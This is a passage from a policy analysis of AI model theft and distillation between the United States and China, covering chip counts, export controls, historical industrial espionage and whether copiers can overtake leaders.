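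Publication also removes the thing that theft would limit. Let P be the months for which a developer keeps a finished model to itself before releasing the weights. Then the formula for the effective lead gains a third term:

$$E = \min(D, L, P)$$

Suppose a Chinese company is nine months ahead, nothing leaks, and it publishes after two months. Its effective lead in that model is two months. If it publishes at once, the lead is zero, and American spies could not shorten it. If it stops publishing, the lead goes back to nine months.

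The lack of any known American theft of a Chinese model is almost no evidence about Chinese security. As long as the best Chinese models are free and weaker than American ones, stealing one would gain Americans almost nothing, so they would have little reason to try even if Chinese laboratories left their servers open to the internet.

### What confounds the comparison

Openness helps to create the lead. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google Brain and Meta before going home, according to an opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think tank. He went to the United States because it had some of the best laboratories, and he could learn from them because they admitted foreigners. Nothing about this was illicit, but it shows why the country in the lead is so often also the more porous one. A country that closed itself off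 might leak less technology, but it might also develop less. Accordingly, there are few historical cases of a closed country holding a broad technological lead over an open one, which is the situation premise 3 concerns.

The other factors also respond to who is ahead. China has tightened its controls on AI researchers as its models have improved, which lowers X just as V rises. American effort may be rising at the same time. In 2025 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency's leaders wanted above all to help American companies keep a decisive advantage in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries (Axios, *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). According to the Chinese commerce ministry, by September 2026 he was calling Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage (Xinhua, *China slams U.S. espionage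 against Chinese enterprises*, 2026). Targeting a company does not mean passing its secrets to American competitors, but C would probably change if China pulled ahead, so a k estimated from today's thefts could be too high.

The form of the secret also matters. Slater and Lowell carried designs in their heads, and Cheng passed on facts. None of these cases resembles a hacker copying a model's weights, which travel controls do little to prevent. AI probably has no single k. For algorithmic secrets, which depend on people, k is likely well above 1, because Chinese companies can recruit from American laboratories much more easily than Americans can recruit in Hangzhou. For weights, it could be much closer to 1.

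If China took the lead, the United States would probably make serious attempts to steal its technology, since the British and American cases show very different followers trying to copy leaders that would not share. The cases give much less reason to think these attempts would succeed quickly. Britain lost its textile secrets to emigrants it could not stop from leaving, whereas China can stop most of its engineers from going abroad.

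## What stolen weights are worth without enough chips

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, and the United States has several times as many AI chips as China. Premise 2, that the rival can use what it takes, is therefore weakest for thefts by China, which are probably easier to carry out than thefts by the United States. The United States uses export controls to keep China short of chips. The shortage makes a stolen American model less useful to China, but it also gives Chinese developers more reason to steal a model instead of training one.

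### What it takes to run a stolen model

Training a model, including the experiments that precede it, occupies many thousands of chips for months and then ends, while inference needs chips for as long as anybody uses the model. Someone who steals the weights can skip the training but still needs just as many chips for inference.

The weights have to fit into the chips' memory. The Chinese developer Z.ai designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that takes up 3,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 38 H100s. Each task in progress also needs memory, so 50 H100s is a reasonable estimate for running one copy. American developers keep the sizes of their best models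 secret, so the figure for those could be much higher or lower.

One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once, because the chips can apply the same weights to a whole batch of requests. An agency that only wants to find out what a model can do needs a single copy. Speeding up AI research with AI could take thousands of copies, plus more chips to run the experiments. A large hacking campaign could also take many copies if it uses separate agents to search thousands of programs and networks for weeks.

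### How many copies each country could run

The number of copies a country can run is

$$N = \frac{s \, T \, f}{c}$$

where s is its share of the world's AI compute, T is the world total, f is the fraction of its chips that it devotes to the model, and c is the number of chips each copy needs.

*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a US Federal Reserve note, puts the United States' share of high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

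| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high-end AI compute | 74% | 14% |
| H100-equivalents | 14.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Copies, using every chip | 296,000 | 56,000 |
| Copies, using a tenth of the chips | 29,600 | 5,600 |

The United States could run about 5.3 times as many copies as China. This ratio does not depend on the guess of 50 chips per copy, as long as both countries need the same number. Even with this shortage of chips, a stolen model would still be useful to China. If each of its 5,600 copies handled 50 tasks at once, China would have 280,000 AI workers running on a tenth of its chips.

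The shares are uncertain because Haag's figures come from a sample that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and he calls the Chinese data unreliable. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) cites estimates of 50 to 75 per cent for the American share, so 74 per cent is near the top of that range. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power.

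Estimates of China's absolute total are better supported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the work that China's AI industry does and reached 2.8 million, though its author says it involved much more guesswork. China has acquired more chips since then. ServerNews (2026) reports an October study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million that it rents abroad.

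No single company controls all of a country's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers. Moonshot could not run 5,600 copies of a stolen model unless Beijing requisitioned chips from larger companies. Moonshot already struggles to serve its own customers. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that after releasing Kimi K3, the company neared the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity.

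The gap is wider between the largest sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat the buildings could shed, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much. At 50 chips per copy, Horinger could run about 1,600 copies and Colossus 2 nearly 23,000.

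For inference, the national ratio matters more than the ratio between the largest sites. A large training run works best on many chips linked closely together, but copies of a finished model do not need to communicate with each other, so a thief could spread them over dozens of smaller data centres. China is much further behind the United States in chips than in data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States, a ratio of 2.3.

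### Two opposite effects of export controls

Export controls reduce the number of copies a thief can run, which lowers the value of a stolen AI model. They also slow training, which raises the value of stealing compared with training. A small theoretical model shows when each effect is stronger.

Suppose a country has K chips and cares about the next M months. Developing a model as good as its rival's would take W chip-months, and each copy needs c chips. If the country steals the model at the start, it gets KM/c copy-months of use. If it trains its own model first, it gets (KM − W)/c, or nothing if W is larger than KM. The gain from stealing is the difference:

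$$G = \frac{\min(KM, \, W)}{c}$$

In this invented example, M is 12 months, W is 3 million chip-months and c is 50.

| Chips | Months to train | Copy-months after training | Copy-months after theft | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 180,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| 500,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| 250,000 | 12 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 |

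If the country's supply falls from a million chips to 250,000, a stolen model is only a quarter as useful, but the gain from stealing it stays the same because the theft saves twelve months instead of three and provides all of the country's use of such a model instead of a quarter. If the first few thousand copies are worth more than later ones, as seems likely, the gain rises. Losing more chips reduces the gain only once the country has too few to train a comparable model within the period.

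China seems to be above that point. Its developers train models that trail the American ones by months, so for now tighter controls probably strengthen their motive to steal. This would change if a leading model came to need more compute than any Chinese developer could assemble. It would also change if a thief needed a minimum number of copies, for example to automate most AI research, and could no longer run that many.

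Export controls lengthen the development lead, D, in the formula E = min(D, L), but have little effect on the theft lag for weights, L. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of nine months. If the theft lag is four months, a successful theft would save China two and a half months with a development lead of six and a half months, or five months with a lead of nine.

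Distillation also helps with the chip shortage because it uses the rival's chips. Claude answered Alibaba's requests, and those that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on from their own customers, on hardware run by Anthropic's suppliers. A developer with stolen weights has to find its own computing power to run them. Chip controls therefore limit the use of stolen weights but make distillation more valuable, at least until American companies manage to block the accounts used for it.

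### The controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the restrictions and began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so three million would be enough for another 60,000 copies.

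Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Nobody outside the industry knows how many, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. A rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

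Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally abolishes a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

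"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export law uses for chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, enough for 15 copies of the model in the example. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work together as a unit, but a thief could run 15 copies in each of several unconnected data centres. A developer could not train a leading model that way. The rule therefore hinders training much more than inference, which makes stealing weights relatively more attractive.

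The new rule's first effects are on training. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke anonymously to The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release its 3-trillion-parameter model in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into 2027. These forecasts come from inside companies that want the rule dropped. Rental prices offer some independent evidence. The price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The 7 per cent fall could also have other causes.

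If the rule removed all of the million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China rents abroad, China would still have 3.6 million, enough to run 72,000 copies at full use instead of 92,000. The loss would grow, because before the rule the institute expected China to be renting 2.8 million of its 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The actual loss depends on enforcement. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group says Washington could bargain the controls away in talks with China or enforce them firmly, but thinks something in between is more likely.

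### Smuggled chips and Huawei's substitutes

Smuggling already makes up for part of the chip shortage. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total and enough for about 13,000 copies. Trade records suggest that many shipments go unreported. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

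Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times the work of an H100. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's output provides roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor that holds a model's weights while it runs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

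Huawei's chips are better suited to running a stolen model than to training a rival one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. China's Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible.

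Inference on Chinese chips is already routine. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they run several popular models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reports that DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. A thief would still have to adapt an American model to Huawei's hardware, but DeepSeek has published code that would help. Efficiency is a smaller problem than supply. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* judged Huawei's 2025 system about half as cost-efficient as American equipment, a difference a government could easily afford for an important purpose.

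### Uses that need few copies, and falling costs

Some of the most worrying uses of a stolen model need very little hardware. A few copies could search a country's power-grid software for flaws or help a small team design a weapon.

A thief could also use a single copy of a stolen model as a teacher for distillation. At 10,000 tokens a second, the copy would take about a week to produce as much text as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, without the provider's safeguards to block it. The thief would also have the reasoning traces and probabilities that American companies hide from customers. It could then train a smaller model that needs far fewer chips, as DeepSeek did with R1.

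Running costs are also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country with 5.3 times fewer chips than its rival could, in about eight months, do as much work at today's level of ability as its rival can do now. Chip controls can therefore only briefly delay a use that needs a fixed number of copies.

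A thief would not get the whole 13-fold saving, though. Much of it comes from new models that reach an old score with less computing, and a stolen file does not change. Chinese laboratories are good at designing such models. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, described DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods for reducing the memory and computing needed to process long texts. But these methods are part of a model's design, so a thief would have to retrain a stolen model to add them. Inference becomes more efficient for the leader too, so these savings do not close the gap where the relative number of copies matters. If both countries use the same model to look for software flaws, the one with five times as many copies can check more of its own programs before the other attacks them.

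### If the United States stole a Chinese model

If the United States stole the weights of a leading Chinese model, it would have enough chips to run about five times as many copies as all of China could, and many more than the company that built the model. One successful theft would remove any lead the model had given China and leave the United States better able than China to exploit it.

This partly offsets the difference in security. The ratio k compared the two countries' exposure, capacity to steal and ability to use what they take. In the invented example where security matters more, k was 8, on the assumption that both countries could make equal use of stolen technology. If the value of stolen weights is instead proportional to the number of copies the thief can run, the calculation becomes

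$$k = 8 \times \frac{14}{74} \approx 1.5$$

The chip gap would then cancel most of China's advantage in stealing weights. For uses that need only a few copies, both countries have enough chips and k stays at 8.

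## Whether copying keeps a country behind

A thief with enough chips can run a stolen model, but building a better one takes knowledge. A common claim is that a country living on stolen technology always remains a follower, because the leader has moved on by the time the country's engineers have reproduced a design. On this view, stolen papers also leave out the tacit knowledge of the people who wrote them, and copying uses up money and talent that could have gone into research, so the country slowly loses the ability to invent. In an article quoted by OODA Loop, Erik Meyersson, who studied East German espionage with Albrecht Glitz, described espionage as "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

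A simple model separates these effects. Let g be the copier's gap behind the leader, in years. The leader advances by one year each year. The copier's own research adds a years of progress each year, and theft closes a fraction s of the remaining gap. The gap then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 1 - a - s\,g$$

If a is below 1, the gap settles at (1 − a)/s, which is one year when a and s are both 0.5. More theft narrows the gap unless it displaces the copier's own research. For example, if theft (s) rises to 0.75 while research (a) falls to 0.25, the gap is still one year. Theft alone cannot put the copier ahead, because once it catches up there is nothing left to steal. Overtaking requires a above 1, so whether copying keeps a country behind depends on how it affects that country's own research.

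### The Soviet copies of the IBM 360

The Soviet Union is the standard example of a country trapped by copying. In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, and the widely used Minsk-32 ran for only 20 hours on average before failing, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). The Soviet government decided to build its own version of the 360, known as Ryad ("row") or the Unified System. In late 1968 it persuaded five East European allies to join, although they already had their own computer programmes and did not want to depend on Soviet machines.

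Accounts differ on when Moscow made the decision. The official history gives December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaking it at least five years earlier. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified archives to show that Soviet leaders admitted in 1967 that their earlier efforts had failed and that the gap was still growing. The leaders then chose to borrow American designs and ignored alternatives that leading Soviet scientists had proposed.

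The choice was attractive because IBM's design worked and a compatible machine could use IBM's large library of software. The CIA thought the idea was sound. But the planners had hoped to start series production in 1970, and by 1973 the programme was at least three years late. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years.

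The 1980 assessment gives examples of what a copier lacks. IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of its software, was almost useless on Soviet circuits, which ran at different speeds. Western experts judged that copying IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. Managers struggled to motivate the young programmers, who found the work tedious. For one large model, Soviet engineers used circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four. The Soviet engineers had probably read Western articles praising such boards without realising that American designers had since lost enthusiasm for them because factories could not make them reliably.

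Copying also committed the Soviet bloc to IBM's future choices. Once customers had trained staff and written programs for Ryad machines, later models had to stay compatible. When IBM moved more of its operating system into secret microcode, the CIA expected the Soviets to spy on IBM more to keep up.

It is much less clear that copying caused the lag. The gap was growing before Ryad began. The CIA blamed the delays on scarce components, outdated production methods and weak coordination, all of which would have hampered a Soviet design too. East Germany's results are also evidence against copying as the cause. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system and was somewhat faster than the comparable IBM 360/50, and part of its logic did not seem to come from any similar Western machine. East German engineers followed the same plan as their Soviet colleagues but had better manufacturing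 skills.

The Soviet Union could already design fast computers when it decided to copy the IBM 360 for its Ryad series, so it had something to lose by copying. The BESM-6, a Soviet-designed scientific computer, took 1.1 microseconds to do an addition, compared with 1.3 for the IBM 360-65. But it had a small fraction of the IBM machine's memory, and one fast computer does not prove that Soviet factories could have produced a whole compatible family. Copying probably made it harder to close an existing lag, but nobody can say how the alternatives would have turned out.

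### How far espionage displaced East German research

A December 2016 draft of Glitz and Meyersson's paper on East Germany measures this displacement by comparing the flow of stolen information into each industry with the patents that industry applied for over the next three years. When the flow rose by one standard deviation, East German patenting fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. West German patenting did not change, as one would expect if the effect came from East German companies relying on the stolen material.

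The draft estimates that if East Germany had stolen nothing and done no extra research to compensate, its productivity gap with West Germany would have been about 0.075 wider on a logarithmic scale, or nearly 8 per cent. If it had replaced the stolen information with more research of its own, the gap would have been only 0.056 wider. Doing less research therefore cancelled about a quarter of what East Germany gained from espionage, but it was still better off for stealing, at least over those two decades.

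Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because engineers who adapt a West German machine may learn a great deal and have nothing new to patent. The loss could also appear only after the period the data cover. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that East German companies may have suffered after reunification in 1990, when they lost their informants and had to compete with Western companies that had decades of research experience, but leave this to future research.

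### Copiers that went on to lead

Soviet nuclear weapons are the clearest counterexample from the same country. The project's leaders copied the American bomb first because they knew it would work, although Soviet physicists already had a lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951. Britain arrested the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs in 1950, a year before American physicists worked out how to build a two-stage hydrogen bomb, so the Soviets had to find that design largely by themselves. They tested one in November 1955, three years after the Americans, by dropping it from an aircraft, which the United States did not do until six months later. Copying the first bomb did not stop their research on later ones. However, few Soviet industries had physicists of that quality or such a strong claim on the state's resources.

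Several Asian industries started by copying and later led. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) cites Japan as the most striking national example of how much innovation depends on outside knowledge. Japanese companies licensed the transistor from the United States in the 1950s and sold about half the world's semiconductors by the late 1980s. South Korea's Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from the American company Micron in 1983 and was the largest maker of memory chips about ten years later. ATL, the company that China's CATL later split from, licensed a battery patent from Bell Labs in the United States. The batteries swelled after repeated charging until ATL's engineers changed the electrolyte.

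These companies mostly paid for the technology, and a seller can provide manuals, training and answers to questions, which a thief usually doesn't get. The American chemical industry of the nineteenth century is a closer parallel to leakage. According to *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026), it caught up with the world's best by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them. These chemists also brought their tacit knowledge.

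Kao and Tadepalli mainly study modern espionage against American companies. They collected 164 publicly disclosed incidents between 1995 and 2024, 80 per cent of which benefited China. Companies that lost information had about 40 per cent less revenue and research spending five years later, while companies that thieves tried and failed to rob showed no such fall. American exports in the affected industries also fell by 40 per cent over ten years, but the study found no sign that Chinese exporters gained market share as a result.

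This fits the idea that theft alone does not put a country in the lead, but also shows that theft can narrow a gap by slowing the leader's research, which the model above leaves out. The export figures are less reliable than the company figures, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the espionage had failed. The export figures would also exclude any gains that Chinese companies made at home.

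### What a copier has to know already

Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity helps explain why some copiers do much better than others. They define it as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the company's staff already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming.

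Research therefore both produces inventions and makes a company's staff better at using other people's. A company that neglects a field early on may never be able to enter it, since its staff cannot tell which outside ideas matter. In the model, this means s depends on a. If a country lets its research fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and its ability to use stolen material also halves, the gap grows from one year to three.

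Secrecy makes stolen technology harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal argue that when a technology is changing quickly, a company should expose many of its staff to outside ideas, because nobody knows in advance who will find a use for them. But an intelligence service has to show stolen material to as few people as possible. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite, considers East Germany's technical espionage a failure partly for this reason.

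The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli go further. They argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that the most advanced weapons have become too complex to copy profitably, so latecomers cannot catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China had great difficulty imitating American stealth fighters, although it had far better means of spying.

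Copying a modern weapon is difficult because any one of a huge number of small faults can make it fail. An article in War on the Rocks gives 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of software as an example of a relatively small error rate. At that rate, a million lines would contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter has several million lines. Engineers learn to find such faults by working on large projects, and a stolen blueprint does not list the faults that the original designers found and removed. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

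China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. This is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument, since they claim only that imitation no longer saves much time or money. It also shows that a country that struggles to copy technology need not stay behind permanently if it builds up its own industry in the meantime.

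### Whether model weights are an exception

The argument that copying keeps a country behind mostly does not apply to model weights. A large model works even though nobody, including the engineers who trained it, fully understands how its billions of numbers produce its answers. A copy of the file is exact, while copied hardware can have missing parts or badly machined surfaces. IBM's microcode failed on Soviet circuits, but a model's arithmetic can be rewritten for different chips. The thief still needs engineers who can run large models, and China has plenty of them.

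A stolen model file becomes outdated, however. Suppose the leader finishes a better model every six months and the thief steals each one four months after it is finished. The thief then has the latest model for two months out of every six and is one generation behind for the other four. To keep that position, the thief has to succeed twice a year against a developer that may have discovered the earlier thefts. Improving the stolen model would make the thief less dependent on the next theft, but that requires training data, practice problems and methods that are not in the file.

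Stolen model weights could completely break the pattern of copying keeping a country behind. Unlike a stolen radar, which cannot design the next radar, a stolen model may be able to do AI research. It could write training code, run experiments and explain techniques that its new owners had never used. Theft would then improve the copier's ability to do its own research instead of weakening it, and the old argument that thieves fail to learn would no longer apply. This would not necessarily put China ahead, because the leader would have the same artificial researchers and, if the leader were the United States, several times as many chips for them to use.

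### Distillation and original research in China

A Shanghai Jiao Tong University team trained an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1, a method called distillation, but warned against relying on it too much. According to AsiaOne, the team worried that distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by companies with stronger models.

ByteDance seems to have acted on a similar principle. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil rival companies' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic's September report nor the American agencies' joint advisory names ByteDance among the distillers. Models from several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's.

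So far, ByteDance has fallen behind the rivals that copied, although it abstained. This suggests that distillation speeds up progress, but ByteDance is only one company and differs from its rivals in many other ways. The account of the ban is also second-hand, and a company can escape accusation by hiding its distillation well. Three years may be too short for any benefit of independence to show. If American companies block distillation, ByteDance's position relative to its Chinese rivals would be a better test.

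There is little sign that distillation has made Chinese laboratories stop inventing. In 2024 DeepSeek published a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many American researchers have since adopted for reinforcement learning. Earlier methods often needed a second large model to estimate how well the first should be doing. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the others. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its score is

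$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts. If two attempts out of eight succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful answers more likely and the failures less likely. Leaving out the second model saves memory and computing.

DeepSeek developed the GRPO method for its own training, which a company that had lost the ability to do research probably could not have done. But one method is not enough to show how much research Chinese companies would have done without distillation.

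### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

Training with GRPO also means that a distilled model need not remain weaker than its teacher. Distillation alone can at best produce an exact imitation of the teacher, but GRPO's reward depends on whether the answer is right, regardless of what the teacher would have said. DeepMind's AlphaGo similarly learned the board game Go by imitating human experts and then by playing against itself, and it beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

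Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, so it helps to begin with distillation. CNAS describes the combination as a cycle in which a student model that has imitated good solutions can solve harder practice problems, learns better strategies from them, and provides better material for training the next model.

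Even without reinforcement learning, a student can improve on its teacher's average performance if the developer discards wrong answers. Suppose a teacher has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent. With four attempts at each problem, the developer will get at least one correct answer to

$$1 - 0.4^4 \approx 97\%$$

of the problems. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, and the developer needs a way to recognise the right answers.

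In 2025, the Chinese company Skywork reported that a distilled model had overtaken the model it was distilled from in mathematics. Skywork started with a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model's average score on two sets of competition mathematics problems and a programming test rose from 57.8 to 72.8 per cent. It beat R1 on both sets of mathematics problems and roughly matched it in programming, although R1 has about twenty times as many parameters.

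This shows that a student model can surpass its teacher, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answers. It is weaker evidence for subjects such as law or strategy, where the developer needs a person or a strong model to judge each attempt. If the judge is an American model, as in DeepSeek's use of Claude, the student's progress still depends partly on American technology.

A teacher model is also easier to overtake than the company that built it, because the teacher stays fixed while the American developer keeps training new models with the same kind of reinforcement learning and more chips. A Chinese company that starts by training on Claude's answers can build a better model than the one it copied and still be behind Anthropic's next release.

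## How one-way leakage changes the incentive to race

A company that starts from a competitor's work can stay close behind for less money than the competitor spent. If following is cheap enough, companies have little reason to lead, yet American companies still spend billions training frontier models. Leakage changes what both countries gain by racing, and when it is one-way, the change is different for each country.

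### The economics of imitation

Economists had long argued that cheap imitation discourages innovation, but nobody had measured the cost of imitation until Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner did in 1981. They collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that, on average, imitating a product legally cost about 65 per cent as much as developing it and took about 70 per cent as long. No competitor had yet copied 14 of the products, so the figures for those are the innovators' estimates.

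The results varied widely. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent of what the innovator had spent or more than 90 per cent. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not disclose. Someone who stole that know-how would presumably spend less than these law-abiding imitators did.

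Cheap imitation did not stop the companies Mansfield studied from innovating. Competitors copied 60 per cent of their successful patented products within four years, but the innovators mostly expected to make money anyway. In Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations worries that American AI companies will be unable to justify their spending on training if Chinese companies can copy the results for free. Mansfield's findings suggest that whether the spending is justified depends on how much a company can earn before the copies arrive, and an AI company may have only a few months.

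OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI had revealed little about its methods, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, so they could focus their effort on it. DeepSeek may have taken longer than four months, since it could have started work on reasoning models before o1 came out.

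### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Most estimates from 2026 fall within that range. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills. It finds that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

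American developers give similar figures. On a podcast transcribed in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimated a lead of six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI estimated about six months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said about six months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Chhabra said the lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation, but he gave no calculation, and Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look important.

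How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends heavily on the skill tested. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did much worse in the joint British and American tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

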